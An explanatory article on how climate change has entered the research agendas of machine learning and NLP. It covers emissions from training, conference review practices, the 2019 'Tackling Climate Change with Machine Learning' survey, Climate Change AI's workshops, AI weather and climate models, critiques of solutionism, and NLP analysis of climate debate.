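# Climate change on the research agenda of machine learning and natural language processing

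## What does it mean to put climate change on a field's research agenda?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Natural language processing (NLP) deals with getting computers to handle human language, and it now relies mostly on machine learning. Since 2019, some researchers in both fields have argued that climate change should affect what they work on and how they run their experiments. In *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research*, Hershcovich, Bingler and colleagues (2022) argued that climate awareness belongs in the mainstream of NLP and not just in a specialist corner of it, and that people who discuss NLP and the environment should also consider the good that NLP can do. Ideally, they added, researchers should always consider environmental impact when deciding which experiments to carry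 out.

A reader can accept any one of these three claims without the others. One researcher might want every NLP paper to report its electricity use but doubt that NLP can do much about climate change. Another might build search tools for climate policy documents but think the experiments use too little electricity to worry about. A third might care about both electricity use and climate applications but be content to discuss them in a specialist workshop.

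The claims also apply to different people. Whether climate is mainstream depends on institutions, through the subjects that conferences list and the papers that reviewers take seriously. The claim about positive impact concerns how people discuss NLP and the environment, which Hershcovich and colleagues thought had been too exclusively about efficiency. The choice of experiments is up to the individual researcher, before the computing starts, and is the only point on which they soften their language, with the word "ideally". Changing an agenda requires some people to do different work, and they concede that awareness does not by itself change what people do.

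Between 2019 and 2024, a short series of publications raised climate change as a concern for machine learning and NLP. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the financial cost and emissions of training NLP models (*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019)), and David Rolnick and colleagues surveyed ways to use machine learning against climate change. In 2020 Roy Schwartz and colleagues proposed "Green AI", in which research is judged by how much computation it uses as well as by its accuracy. In a workshop paper, *The Climate Change Debate and Natural Language Processing*, Stede and Patz (2021) observed that NLP had paid little attention to climate change. Arase, Blunsom and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient NLP policy document*, presented a working group's proposals for more efficient computation to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the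 main scholarly body in NLP. In 2022 Hershcovich and colleagues introduced a short form for reporting a model's climate performance. The first ClimateNLP workshop met in Bangkok in August 2024, and its organisers wrote in ACL's *The 1st Workshop on Natural Language Processing Meets Climate Change* (2024) that they wanted it to become a premier venue for such research.

### Terms of computing and emissions

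A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words come next. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them. Training means setting the parameters from data. Inference means running the trained model on new input, for instance to answer a user's question. One answer takes very little computation compared with training, but a popular system gives a great many answers.

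Before training starts, researchers have to choose some settings by hand, called hyperparameters, such as how far each step of training may move the parameters. They usually can't work out the best values in advance, so they train the model repeatedly with different settings and keep the version that does best. Because of this process, called hyperparameter search, researchers may train and discard dozens of models to produce a single published one.

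Electricity use is measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and one kilowatt-hour is what a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour. How much warming a kilowatt-hour causes depends on the power stations that supply it. Carbon intensity is the number of grams of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour at a given place and time. CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, is a single unit for all greenhouse gases, with each gas weighted by how much it warms the planet.

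Suppose that eight processors drawing 300 watts each train a model for 24 hours, using 2.4 kW × 24 h = 57.6 kWh. On a grid with a carbon intensity of 400 g/kWh, the run emits about 23 kg of CO2e, compared with about 2.9 kg on a grid at 50 g/kWh. If the researchers try twenty settings on the dirtier grid, they emit roughly 460 kg. These figures are invented, but they show why the people who make these proposals care about the choice of experiments as well as the size of the final model.

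Two more terms, mitigation and adaptation, come from climate policy. Climate Change AI's *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2026), the web page for a workshop series at machine learning conferences, describes mitigation as reducing greenhouse gas emissions and adaptation as helping society respond to the effects of climate change. For example, a program that helps a grid operator use more wind power serves mitigation, while one that sorts emergency messages during a flood serves adaptation.

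### How a field without a planner sets its agenda

The research agenda in NLP and machine learning is roughly the sum of thousands of people's guesses about what their peers will publish, fund and hire for, since nobody assigns topics. This group has grown fast. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) counted 715 different authors at ACL venues in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022.

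In machine learning and NLP, unlike in most sciences, conferences matter more than journals. The leading NLP conferences are ACL (the Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics) and EMNLP (the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing). The leading machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). All four select papers through peer review, in which other researchers judge each submission.

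ACL and EMNLP review papers through a shared system, ACL Rolling Review, which requires authors to pick a topic area when they submit. The area helps determine who reviews the paper, and so whether the reviewers know its subject. By late 2026 the list had thirty standing areas, including "Efficient Methods for NLP" but not climate. ACL Rolling Review's *Area Keywords at ARR* (2024) gives a long list of keywords, and climate is not among them either. The system accepts all topics in the field, so authors can still submit climate papers under "NLP Applications" or the area for computational social science.

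The list of areas can change. In April 2024 the organisers added two areas "in response to many requests", and explained that they could later use keywords to see which subtopics were growing enough to need their own area. Clinical NLP was then a keyword under "NLP Applications", but by late 2026 "Clinical and Biomedical Applications" was an area. So an application can become an area if enough people submit work on it and ask. Each conference may also set a special theme for a year, which is a quicker but more temporary way onto the agenda. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* (2025), for example, set an interdisciplinary theme.

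Reviewers' habits can work against applied papers even when the call for papers invites them. Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) describe in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* how work on real-world problems fares at NeurIPS and ICML. Reviewers ask for results on familiar datasets that have little to do with the problem, or dismiss all of agriculture or ecology as too narrow. They mark down methods as too simple when simplicity was the goal. Matching papers to reviewers by keyword also goes wrong with words like "forests" and "energy", which name algorithms as well as things in the world. Rolnick and colleagues grant that some applied papers are too narrow for these venues. Their account comes from experience and includes no count of reviews, so it makes the obstacles believable but doesn't show how often they get a good paper rejected.

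A benchmark is a shared dataset with a fixed scoring rule, which lets research groups compare their systems by a single number. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the history of AI research through interviews and computational analysis, and contrasts benchmarking with the slower way of judging work common in basic science. Scientists who decide over several years whether to build on a finding can weigh cost, efficiency and explanation along with accuracy, while leaderboards mostly rank systems by accuracy. By their account, benchmarking gave the field rapid progress and clear signals, but also narrowed its focus to ever-larger models and led it to neglect environmental efficiency, among other things. They also credit bigger datasets and better computing hardware for the rise of those models, so benchmarks are only part of the cause.

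A standard metric can miss what a climate application needs. Labelling land cover in satellite images is an image classification task, usually scored by accuracy. Accuracy doesn't measure how much computation a model uses, which, as Rolnick and colleagues point out, also matters a good deal to someone who has to map a large region on limited equipment.

One of the 26 NLP researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described the immediate goal of a typical paper as "another 2%" and the bold entry that marks the best result in a table. Pursuing such gains uses electricity, since it involves training and testing models repeatedly. In a 2021 survey of the ACL community, respondents said that the pressure for top scores leads to extensive hyperparameter search, and that researchers train many models that nobody ever uses (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and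 Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*). *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis, 2025) attacks the results table itself, partly on environmental grounds. Some of the researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues defended benchmarks, crediting them with bringing researchers together and weeding out methods that people liked for their elegance but that performed badly. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging machine learning by its ideas, finds that the field still judges work by benchmark numbers or by formal guarantees in idealised settings.

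Funders influence a field's research agenda from outside. Senior researchers recalled a time when DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave NLP what one of them called "patient money", with no deliverables attached. One interviewee said this ended in 2001, when Anthony Tether took over the agency and wanted metrics every year. Koch and Peterson date the change to the 1980s, when disappointed government funders pushed AI research towards measurable progress on military and commercial tasks. They argue that in the 2010s large technology firms began to replace government as the strongest outside influence.

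If that history is right, people who address an NLP conference cannot change a good part of the agenda. In the 2021 survey, several respondents who were unconcerned about the field's footprint objected that the ACL is the wrong institution to deal with climate change, and some suggested pushing for regulation, since big technology companies might ignore whatever the ACL decides. The objection is fair for company training runs, but it is weaker against the claim about the mainstream, because the ACL controls its own review areas, themes and submission rules.

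### What separates a workshop topic from a mainstream one

A workshop is a small meeting, usually a day long, that volunteers propose and hold alongside a conference. The ACL invited proposals for its 2024 meeting nearly a year ahead, according to Data-Driven Lab, a research group whose director gave a keynote at the first ClimateNLP workshop. The organisers wanted that workshop because satellite imagery and weather forecasting, which mostly use methods other than NLP, dominate the existing climate workshops in machine learning, according to *Reflections from the first NLP for climate workshop* by Climate Policy Radar, a non-profit that helped to run it. The new workshop accepted 20 papers.

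Submission requirements also differ. Climate Change AI's workshop takes papers of three or four pages, accepts proposals with no experiments yet, and offers mentors to newcomers. A long paper for ACL Rolling Review can be up to eight pages and must describe substantial and completed work. The workshop is the better place for a half-formed idea, or for a climate scientist who has never written for a machine learning audience.

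The weakness of a workshop on climate change is that its audience has already chosen the subject. Rolnick and colleagues value such workshops but warn that they can "silo" work that the wider field would find useful. Hershcovich and colleagues have a related worry, that researchers answer for their environmental impact only if they opt in by sending a paper to a workshop or track on sustainable or efficient NLP.

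A topic can reasonably be called mainstream if people with no special interest in it still have to deal with it when they review papers, choose benchmarks, teach courses or hire. Courses and hiring change slowly. Rolnick and colleagues note that machine learning classes mostly teach algorithms in isolation, and that positions in machine learning for climate or health are growing in number but remain a small share of the total.

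Climate change passes this test only in part, and more fully in machine learning than in natural language processing. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) lists "AI/ML for sustainability" among the topics of the main conference, and NeurIPS still has a separate climate workshop, next held on 11 December 2026 in Sydney. The ACL also has a climate workshop, but no such entry in its call for papers. A line in a call for papers is modest evidence, because it invites submissions but doesn't show how reviewers will judge them.

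### Limiting harm and doing good

People who discuss "green" NLP often conflate the question of how a field should limit the harm from its own computing with the question of whether it should apply its skills to climate problems.

Anyone who trains a model can do something about the emissions this causes, and can estimate them from the training time, power draw and carbon intensity of the electricity. To help with a climate problem, a researcher usually needs partners outside the field, such as a grid operator or a ministry, and the benefit depends on whether anybody uses the tool. An efficient model may still serve a purpose that does nothing for the climate, and a useful climate tool may take a lot of electricity to build.

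The literature largely divides along the same line. The 2019 paper by Strubell and colleagues is about what computing costs. *Computing Research for the Climate Crisis* (Bliss, Bradley and Monteleoni, 2021) sets out an agenda for all of computing in the United States, covering areas such as energy, transport and farming, and mentions only in passing that the growing demand for computation can add to the problem. People can also support efficiency for reasons unrelated to the climate. Arase and colleagues give two reasons for cheaper computation, and the first is that high costs shut much of the community out of research on the best models.

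That may help to explain why efficiency is more established within the ACL than work that applies NLP to climate problems, which has a workshop. The association's executive committee appointed the working group on efficiency, and ACL's *Conference Handbook* lists the efficient NLP policy among the rules that conference organisers must follow.

Hershcovich and colleagues want the field to consider both what its research emits and what good it might do. They object to defining green NLP only as reducing NLP's own environmental impact, and they warn that "green" branding can make efficiency look like a solution even though efficient experiments still produce emissions. Their advice on choosing experiments requires researchers to weigh roughly what a run will emit against the good it might do. Researchers can estimate the emissions by multiplication, but the paper admits that the good has no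 objective measure, because it depends on people's priorities and on guesses about how others will use the work.

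## What did "Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning" propose, and how has it fared?

*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti et al., 2019) is a catalogue by twenty-two researchers of ways machine learning might help address climate change. It is long enough that its chapters have separate authors. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Ng and Demis Hassabis, three of the best-known people in AI. The researchers wrote that many people in machine learning wanted to act on climate change but didn't know how, while other fields had begun to ask for their help.

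The chapters cover thirteen areas. The first six concern mitigation: electricity, transport, buildings and cities, industry, farms and forests, and carbon dioxide removal. The next three cover climate prediction, the effects of climate change on society, and solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight). The last four, on individual action, collective decisions, education and finance, are about getting people and institutions to act.

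A table matches the topics in each area to nine branches of machine learning, so that readers who know a method can find problems to apply it to. The table lists computer vision for every topic under farms and forests, since much of that work relies on satellite and aerial pictures. It lists NLP for policy, finance, education and disaster response, among others, but not for any topic under electricity or transport.

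Many of the proposals carry one or more of three labels. "High Leverage" marks a bottleneck that experts in the area had identified and that Rolnick, Donti and colleagues thought machine learning could help with. "Long-term" means that most of the effect would come after 2040. "Uncertain Impact" means that an application might raise emissions or do some other harm. Storing captured carbon dioxide underground has all three labels. Precision agriculture, in which farmers treat each patch of land according to its needs, is labelled "High Leverage" and also "Uncertain Impact", because a more efficient farm does not necessarily emit less. Rolnick and colleagues say that the labels rest partly on their subjective judgement, so "High Leverage" is an informed opinion rather than an estimate in tonnes of CO2e.

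"Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning" addresses four audiences. It asks researchers to take up problems that need new ideas, and entrepreneurs to bring methods that already work into use. Company leaders could cut waste in supply chains, for instance, and governments could consult machine learning experts when they plan infrastructure and release the data that such work needs. The paper closes by advising anyone who wants to help to find out where their skills fit, find collaborators who know the area, listen to what those collaborators need, and make sure that somebody uses the result. It adds that sound solutions to mundane problems count too.

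### From a prediction to lower emissions

A prediction cuts emissions only if somebody acts differently because of it. One example is electricity forecasting, which has the "High Leverage" label. A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, but solar and wind output changes with the weather, so grid operators keep other plants ready in case clouds arrive early or the wind drops. In 2019 these were often coal and gas plants in a standby mode called spinning reserve, which emits CO2.

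A forecasting model uses past output, results from physical weather models and sometimes images or video to predict how much power a region's solar panels will produce over the next few hours, preferably with a margin of error. The grid operator then decides how much standby plant to run. In an invented example, an operator expects 1,000 megawatts of solar power at noon and keeps 200 megawatts of gas plant on standby because past forecasts have missed by that much. With a better forecast, 120 megawatts would be enough. If each megawatt on standby emits 100 kg of CO2e an hour, the operator avoids 80 × 100 kg = 8 tonnes in that hour. Nothing is saved if the grid's rules require 200 megawatts whatever the forecast.

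In many countries, grid operators do not collect or share the data that a forecasting model would learn from. Even where they do, a model trained on past weather gets worse as the climate changes. Engineers who partly set the power generation schedule by hand may not trust a forecast they cannot interpret. A forecast can also be more accurate on average but less useful, because overestimating power has different consequences from underestimating it. Rolnick, Donti and colleagues describe understanding the value of better forecasts as a research problem in itself, and cite a study of the value of improved solar forecasts in one region of the United States.

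Another of the paper's "High Leverage" proposals was to use satellites to find sources of greenhouse gas emissions. Each greenhouse gas interacts with sunlight at particular wavelengths. Hyperspectral cameras can pick out individual gases because they record up to several hundred bands of colour, compared with three for ordinary cameras. Satellites with such cameras can estimate carbon dioxide and methane to some extent, but in 2019 most of them took coarse images and left large gaps between passes. Ordinary satellite photographs are much sharper, so the idea was to train a model on both kinds of image to fill in the missing detail. Regulators could use the resulting map of emissions to set targets or enforce rules, and pipeline companies could use it to find leaks of methane, a far more potent greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide.

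"Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning" reported only preliminary work on this idea, with no clear results. Synced (2020), an AI news site, reported that the best paper award at the 2020 NeurIPS climate workshop went to a related method, which predicts which oil and gas sites leak the most methane so that companies can repair those first.

Most of the work of stopping leaks comes after the prediction. Suppose that satellites cover 80% of the sites in a region, a model finds 70% of the leaks at those sites, and owners repair half of the leaks they hear about. Then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28% of the leaks are stopped. A model that found 90% would raise this to 36%, while a law that made owners repair every known leak would raise it to 56% with the original model. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a machine learning researcher might do more good by working with a regulator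 than by improving the model.

Cutting leaks could also backfire, because cleaner natural gas could give people a reason to keep using it. Rolnick, Donti and colleagues therefore label the proposals to reduce emissions from fossil fuels "Uncertain Impact" and say that, ideally, an analysis of the whole energy system should come before any such project.

### What climate problems offer machine learning

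"Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning" also appealed to researchers' self-interest, arguing that work on climate problems would improve machine learning itself because it needs things that standard methods do badly. Eyring (2024) makes a similar case from the side of climate modelling, arguing that machine learning has to get better at generalising to new conditions, estimating uncertainty, explaining a model's output, and separating cause from correlation before climate science can make full use of it.

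Power grids are an example of how this might work. Conventional programs stay within a grid's physical limits but are slow on large problems, while machine learning is fast but tends to violate those limits. Priya Donti, a lead author of the 2019 survey and co-founder of the organisation Climate Change AI, has worked on combining the two. In *Why your work matters for climate in more ways than you think*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Donti described putting an optimisation problem inside the model.

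In ordinary training, a forecasting model *h* with parameters θ takes an input *x*, such as weather data, and predicts demand. Training changes θ to reduce the error between the prediction *h*(*x*) and the actual demand *y*. When the model includes an optimisation problem, the prediction goes to a scheduling step, which finds the cheapest plan *z* that would meet the predicted demand within the grid's limits. Training then changes θ to reduce the cost of carrying out *z* when the true demand is *y*. The model learns to avoid the expensive mistakes first, which addresses the problem that a more accurate forecast can be less useful. If plans are judged by their emissions in tonnes of CO2e instead of their cost, the same method trains the model to make forecasts that lead to lower emissions.

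Climate work can also show that a familiar machine learning term is too vague. A "robust" model is usually one that still gives correct outputs when its input changes slightly. Donti pointed out that a grid engineer wants a controller that returns the system to a stable state after a disturbance, and a model can be robust in the first sense but not the second.

The fullest argument for this kind of work is the 2024 position paper by Rolnick and colleagues, who contrast "application-driven" research with the usual "methods-driven" kind. Methods-driven researchers look for general algorithms and test them on standard datasets. Application-driven researchers start from a real problem, work with users to define a good solution, and build in what is already known, such as the laws of physics or the location of each measurement. The two groups also test models differently. The standard test sets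 aside a random sample of the data, which can greatly exaggerate how well a model will do in a region it has never seen. Setting aside whole regions instead gives a more accurate estimate.

According to Rolnick and colleagues, researchers are often shocked by how badly celebrated methods perform outside the benchmarks. On many problems with satellite data, a random forest, a simple and fairly old method that combines many decision trees, beats the vision transformers that computer vision researchers admire. They also give examples of work that proved useful beyond its original purpose. Fourier neural operators, designed for the equations of fluid flow, now help to sharpen climate data and predict the properties of materials. iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, became a popular test of how well models perform when most categories are rare.

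These examples make it plausible that real problems lead to good methods, but advocates picked them, and neither began as a climate problem in the narrow sense. They don't show that a year spent on climate advances machine learning more than a year spent on medicine or robotics, so the main reason to choose climate still has to be helping to address climate change.

Rolnick and colleagues blame reviewers' low marks for applied work more on the habits of methods-driven research than on the conferences' written rules. Reviewers have learned to read "originality" as an unfamiliar algorithm and "quality" as results on familiar data. Three standard test collections alone drew 26,000 citations in 2023. In applied work, the new part may be how the researchers frame the task or carefully combine known methods, and a reviewer can miss it. Rolnick and colleagues also report that success can count against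 a paper, because a common complaint is that if a method works so well, somebody must have thought of it before.

Their remedies are fairly modest. They propose that some reviewers of an applied paper should know the area it comes from, and that reviewers should accept a new task as an original contribution. They also ask applied researchers to explain the area to outsiders and compare their methods with simple, older ones. ICML published the argument in 2024, and a year later *Position: We Need Responsible, Application-Driven (RAD) AI Research* took up the term.

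Career pressure also discourages this work. At a panel covered in VentureBeat's *AI experts urge machine learning researchers to tackle climate change*, one speaker complained that students and researchers feel driven to collect first-author papers, and thought they would do better science and feel better if they worked on problems like climate change. A young researcher who needs papers may not have time to find partners, clean data and agree on a goal. At the same event, Andrew Ng called for methods that can learn from small datasets.

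### Climate Change AI and its workshops

The survey came out alongside Climate Change AI, an organisation that would promote its programme. The Liveability Challenge's *Climate Change AI* describes the organisation as a group of volunteers from universities and industry, founded in June 2019 and registered as a non-profit in the United States two years later. It held its first workshop in June 2019 at ICML in California. By the end of 2025 it had held thirteen workshops at the main machine learning conferences, including one at every NeurIPS since 2019, and events at every UN climate summit over the same period. It also ran an online summer school in 2026, and its *Summer School 2026 Resource Repository* (2026) contains the lectures and tutorials.

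The workshop rules go against some of the practices criticised in the 2024 position paper. Climate Change AI's *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop* (2025) did not require a new algorithm if authors applied an existing one in a new setting. Every submission had to explain how the work could benefit the climate. The organisers accepted indirect routes, such as better software for classifying clouds, which might help scientists understand the climate. They also asked authors to explain why machine learning was needed and how a gain in accuracy would help the climate.

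That last request is useful because it makes authors think about the steps after the prediction. But the organisers ask for a believable route, not for proof that anyone has followed it, so a long list of accepted papers is much stronger evidence of interest than of any effect on emissions.

The workshops' recent themes suggest some unease about the direction of AI. In 2025 the organisers invited debate on classical methods versus very large models. Climate Change AI's *NeurIPS 2026 Workshop* (2026) calls for "ground-up" work that starts from the needs of an application, and mentions smaller models and data that communities collect themselves. The organisers now also require a team to nominate a reviewer if any of its authors has had two or more papers accepted at these workshops or related venues, and may reject the submission unread if the team does not.

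The workshop publishes no proceedings, so authors can submit their work elsewhere. Cambridge University Press' *Call for Papers* (2024) offered a more permanent place for some of it in a special collection of the journal *Environmental Data Science*, open until October 2025. This helps people whose careers depend on publications, although the journal is still some way from the mainstream of machine learning.

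### Which uses have taken hold

Weather forecasting is the clearest success. In *Experts* (Tandon, 2026), a survey of ten specialists for the climate news site Carbon Brief, William Collins of the University of East Anglia says that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now officially issues AI forecasts alongside its traditional ones. He considers the AI systems competitive with the world's best conventional models. Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office explains that they learn from large volumes of weather data to predict the next few hours, then use each prediction as the starting point for the next, up to two weeks ahead. They need far less computing power than models that solve the equations of the atmosphere.

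Good forecasts help people adapt by giving towns and farmers time to prepare, and they feed into the electricity forecasts described above. But good average accuracy can hide weakness on extreme weather, where a bad forecast does the most damage. In April 2026, Carbon Brief's *Climate modelling* page carried the headline that traditional models still "outperform AI" on extreme weather.

Predicting the climate decades ahead is harder because there are no observations of the future to learn from. One approach is to train an emulator, a fast model that imitates a slow physical one. Gavin (2026) reports in *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, that emulators have done well within the range of conditions they were trained on. The AIMIP project has been comparing emulators of the atmosphere. When its researchers raised the ocean's temperature by the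 same amount everywhere, the emulators' responses differed widely and were mostly unreliable.

Gavin explains the failure with an example. The weather in a few hours usually resembles the weather now, and an emulator learns this correlation because it improves its forecasts. If scientists suddenly warm the ocean in a test, a physical model warms up, but the emulator keeps predicting little change. Some emulators that passed the usual tests also failed to conserve energy when the system was disturbed. One proposed remedy is to train emulators on simulations with almost random ocean temperatures, which would never occur in nature but would make it harder to rely on the similarity between present and future weather. None of these emulators can yet predict how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide rose. This is good evidence for the claim that climate problems expose real gaps in machine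 learning, and better evidence than its advocates' own examples, because the gap appeared in a test.

Progress has been slower on replacing parts of climate models with neural networks, an idea that Rolnick, Donti and colleagues labeled "High Leverage" in 2019. They reported that a neural network could imitate a detailed simulation of clouds, the largest source of uncertainty in climate models, with a fraction of the computation. Seven years later, Gavin finds these hybrid models still mostly experimental. Climate models are usually written in Fortran, an old programming language, and are awkward to connect to components in Python. The learned components also crash or produce nonsense more often than the formulas they replace.

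One use of AI that hardly anyone would have listed in 2019 is rewriting climate models to run on modern graphics processors. This used to take years and millions of dollars, and most groups never tried. In August 2026 Koldunov and colleagues showed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could quickly translate a complete ocean model into JAX, a framework for such processors, without compromising the physics. Gavin, who had not heard of agentic AI two years before, thinks climate modelling is a nearly perfect use for it.

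AI has also begun to speed up the reading and writing that climate scientists do. The Star's *AI ‘scientists’ help human ones answer urgent climate questions* (2026) describes a test in which a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to review 79 papers on the Atlantic current system that scientists fear may collapse. The team finished in 46 person-hours, roughly a tenth of the usual time, and AI wrote 42% of the final text. The scientists had to supervise it closely, and Google DeepMind both led the test and makes Gemini.

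Other uses are older and less visible. Jennifer Francis, a scientist at the Woodwell Climate Research Center, has worked with neural networks for almost twenty years, according to the center's *Robots on the rise?*, and her colleagues use AI to map thawing Arctic tundra. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Climate Scientists Use Artificial Intelligence?*, a scientist describes using machine learning to fill gaps in records of extreme heat and checking the results against other observations.

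Almost all of these successes help people to understand or predict the climate. There is less evidence that machine learning has cut emissions, although some mitigation tools were already in use when the survey appeared. Great Britain's grid operator used machine learning to forecast the carbon intensity of its electricity, which lets people shift their use to cleaner hours. In buildings, Rolnick, Donti and colleagues cited an experiment that cut energy use by 20% with a learned controller and only three sensors. But they also cited research that found efficient buildings can lead people to use more energy, typically by 10 to 20%, an effect that can't be detected by measuring only the controller.

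### The charge of technological solutionism

Critics often accuse such work of technological solutionism, or treating a political problem as if it needed only the right tool. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* argues that the technology to deal with climate change already exists, that AI cannot remove most of the obstacles, and that waiting for hypothetical AI solutions would waste scarce time.

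Much of this is in the 2019 survey too. Rolnick, Donti and colleagues warned in their introduction that machine learning is "not a silver bullet", and said they had left out many kinds of climate action because machine learning has nothing to offer there. They wrote that useful technologies had been available for years but societies had not adopted them on a large scale. In one of their examples, at least two Scottish companies in 2006 flew shrimp to Asia for peeling, because labour was cheaper there, and then flew them back for sale. A price on carbon might have stopped these flights, but better route-planning software would not have.

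"Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning" therefore did not make the mistake that critics describe. Its readers still might, because a warning in an introduction has little influence on what people fund afterwards. Donti shared this worry and cited a US government order on AI that discussed power grids mainly in terms of large general-purpose models and text, although grids need many other methods. Donti warned that such misunderstandings can draw money and attention away from effective but less glamorous work. Climate Change AI has also given room to doubters. Its *NeurIPS 2021 Workshop* (2021) opened with the economist Daron Acemoglu asking whether AI is the solution to climate change.

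A harder objection is about who makes the decisions. Machen (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, warns that using AI to make climate policy could narrow the options governments consider and the range of experts and citizens they hear from, and make decisions less accountable. Better accuracy would not solve these problems. The survey's advice to listen to the people affected partly addresses them, but a researcher can listen carefully to a grid operator or a ministry without ever meeting the public that has to live with the result.

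Not everyone who applies machine learning to energy wants to reduce emissions. Donti cited a Greenpeace report that AI had raised oil and gas production by as much as 5% in some cases, and urged researchers to avoid work that clearly runs against climate goals. Climate Change AI can reject such papers from its workshop, but it can't control which machine learning tools oil companies build.

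## Why should climate be part of mainstream NLP, and what has NLP contributed?

Hershcovich and colleagues give three reasons for bringing climate into mainstream NLP. They think most NLP researchers do not know how their own experiments affect the climate. They argue that specialist workshops and conference tracks hold only those who choose to take part responsible. They also worry that calling efficient methods "green" lets people believe the field has dealt with the problem while its total emissions rise.

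Their evidence that researchers are unaware comes mostly from what researchers leave out of their papers. In a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2021, they found none that reported energy use or emissions. Some of those researchers may have had a fair idea of both and left them out because nobody asked. The sample does show that readers of NLP papers usually can't find out what the experiments emitted. This supports the argument nearly as well, since researchers can't compare or discuss unpublished figures.

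Hershcovich and colleagues compare the responsibility of researchers with that of companies. More and more companies have to report their environmental effects, and investors and customers can hold them to their promises, whereas a researcher can leave the matter to whoever later uses the technology. This is a good argument for asking every author about emissions, which a conference could do with a question on the submission form. It is a weaker argument for moving climate applications into the main conference, because nobody has a duty to work on them, and it does no harm if only interested people attend a climate workshop.

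Specialist venues also build up expertise that a main conference might dilute. According to ACL's *The 2nd Workshop on Natural Language Processing Meets Climate Change* (2025), the organisers recruited 45 active reviewers who knew NLP, climate change or both. They included people from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and InfluenceMap, a think tank whose data researchers use to study corporate climate lobbying. A paper on emission targets has a fair chance of reaching a reviewer at the workshop who has read others on the topic, whereas at ACL, which has no climate area, it could easily go to reviewers who know only the method.

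The 2025 workshop also took papers that already had reviews from ACL Rolling Review, so a climate paper could go through the field's ordinary review and still reach specialists.

### The trouble with calling efficiency "green"

Hershcovich and colleagues borrow the idea of greenwashing from business, where a company calls a product green because of one or two features and ignores the rest. Their example is paper from a well-managed forest, which may still come from a mill that emits greenhouse gases and bleaches with chlorine. They object to what other people will take "green" to mean. They don't accuse anyone in NLP of bad faith, and they accept that Schwartz and colleagues, who coined "Green AI", never claimed that efficiency was enough.

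Efficiency and total emissions can rise together. Hershcovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needs of AI models double every ten months. Suppose, for illustration, that hardware and methods become twice as efficient every twenty months. After five years, computing has grown by a factor of 2⁶ = 64, and each unit of computing takes 1/2³ = 1/8 of the electricity. Total electricity use is therefore 64 ÷ 8 = 8 times as high, even though efficiency improved throughout. The efficiency gains may also cause some of the growth in computing, because people tend to use more of something when it gets cheaper.

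Hershcovich and colleagues offer no evidence that the label "green" has misled anyone, and they concede that it has raised awareness. Without the efficiency gains in the example, electricity use would have grown 64-fold instead of eightfold. So their objection is to the word, and they argue for publishing totals alongside savings. They advise authors not to present a relative improvement in efficiency as an absolute improvement for the climate.

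Their own remedy has a similar weakness. They want "Green NLP" to include work that helps the climate as well as work that saves computing. But the broader label could make a wasteful project look green if its researchers can name a climate problem it might one day help with.

### A debate made of text

People argue about climate policy largely in writing and speech, in newspapers, parliaments, company reports and social media. In 2021, Stede and Patz, a computational linguist and a political scientist, gave this as a reason to apply NLP to climate change. Social scientists had studied this material for decades, but NLP researchers had done little work on it. Stede and Patz listed seven publications from NLP and AI meetings between 2014 and 2020. In one of them, climate change was only one of five subjects on which a program had to identify Twitter users' views.

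NLP researchers had also stuck to news, blogs and Twitter, which Stede and Patz call "the usual suspects". Social scientists had studied the British parliament's debate on the 2008 Climate Change Bill, oil companies' environmental reports, and 1,885 citizens' submissions to an Irish assembly on climate change. These collections are small by NLP standards but closer to policymaking.

Stance detection is a good example of what NLP could learn from this work. A stance classifier reads a text and guesses the author's position, usually "for", "against" or "neither". Stede and Patz point to a finer scheme by Jonas Anshelm and Martin Hultman, with four positions:

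- Industrial fatalists expect catastrophe and look to technology for the answer.
- Green Keynesians see climate change as one symptom of a wider ecological crisis and want to redistribute the world's resources.
- Eco-socialists blame capitalism's pursuit of growth.
- Climate sceptics deny that human emissions are responsible and see no need for large interventions.

An ordinary classifier would group the first three together because they all accept that climate change is a serious problem. Grouping them may not matter much when analyzing a quarrel on Twitter, but it does in a parliament, where an industrial fatalist and an eco-socialist would vote for very different laws.

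Social scientists also ask whether a program measures what its users think it measures. When Stede and Patz's group searched newspapers for "climate change", they got many wine columns and restaurant reviews. Terms also change over time, and older texts often use "greenhouse effect" instead. Mistakes are worse when the results name people. One researcher used standard name-recognition software to find people connected with both philanthropy and misinformation campaigns, and a wrong match could hurt an innocent person.

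In return, NLP can offer social scientists better ways to find relevant texts than searching for two fixed phrases, as most of the studies did, and methods that use grammar and word order instead of only counting words. In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020) studied how writers use other people's opinions in an argument. As Stede and Patz describe the method, a program analyses the grammar of each sentence, and hand-written patterns then extract the statements of opinion. From these, researchers can tell whether a writer quotes a source to support their own side or to cast doubt on their opponents. "Leading researchers have shown" and "activists insist" can introduce the same claim with opposite effects, which a simple word count would easily miss.

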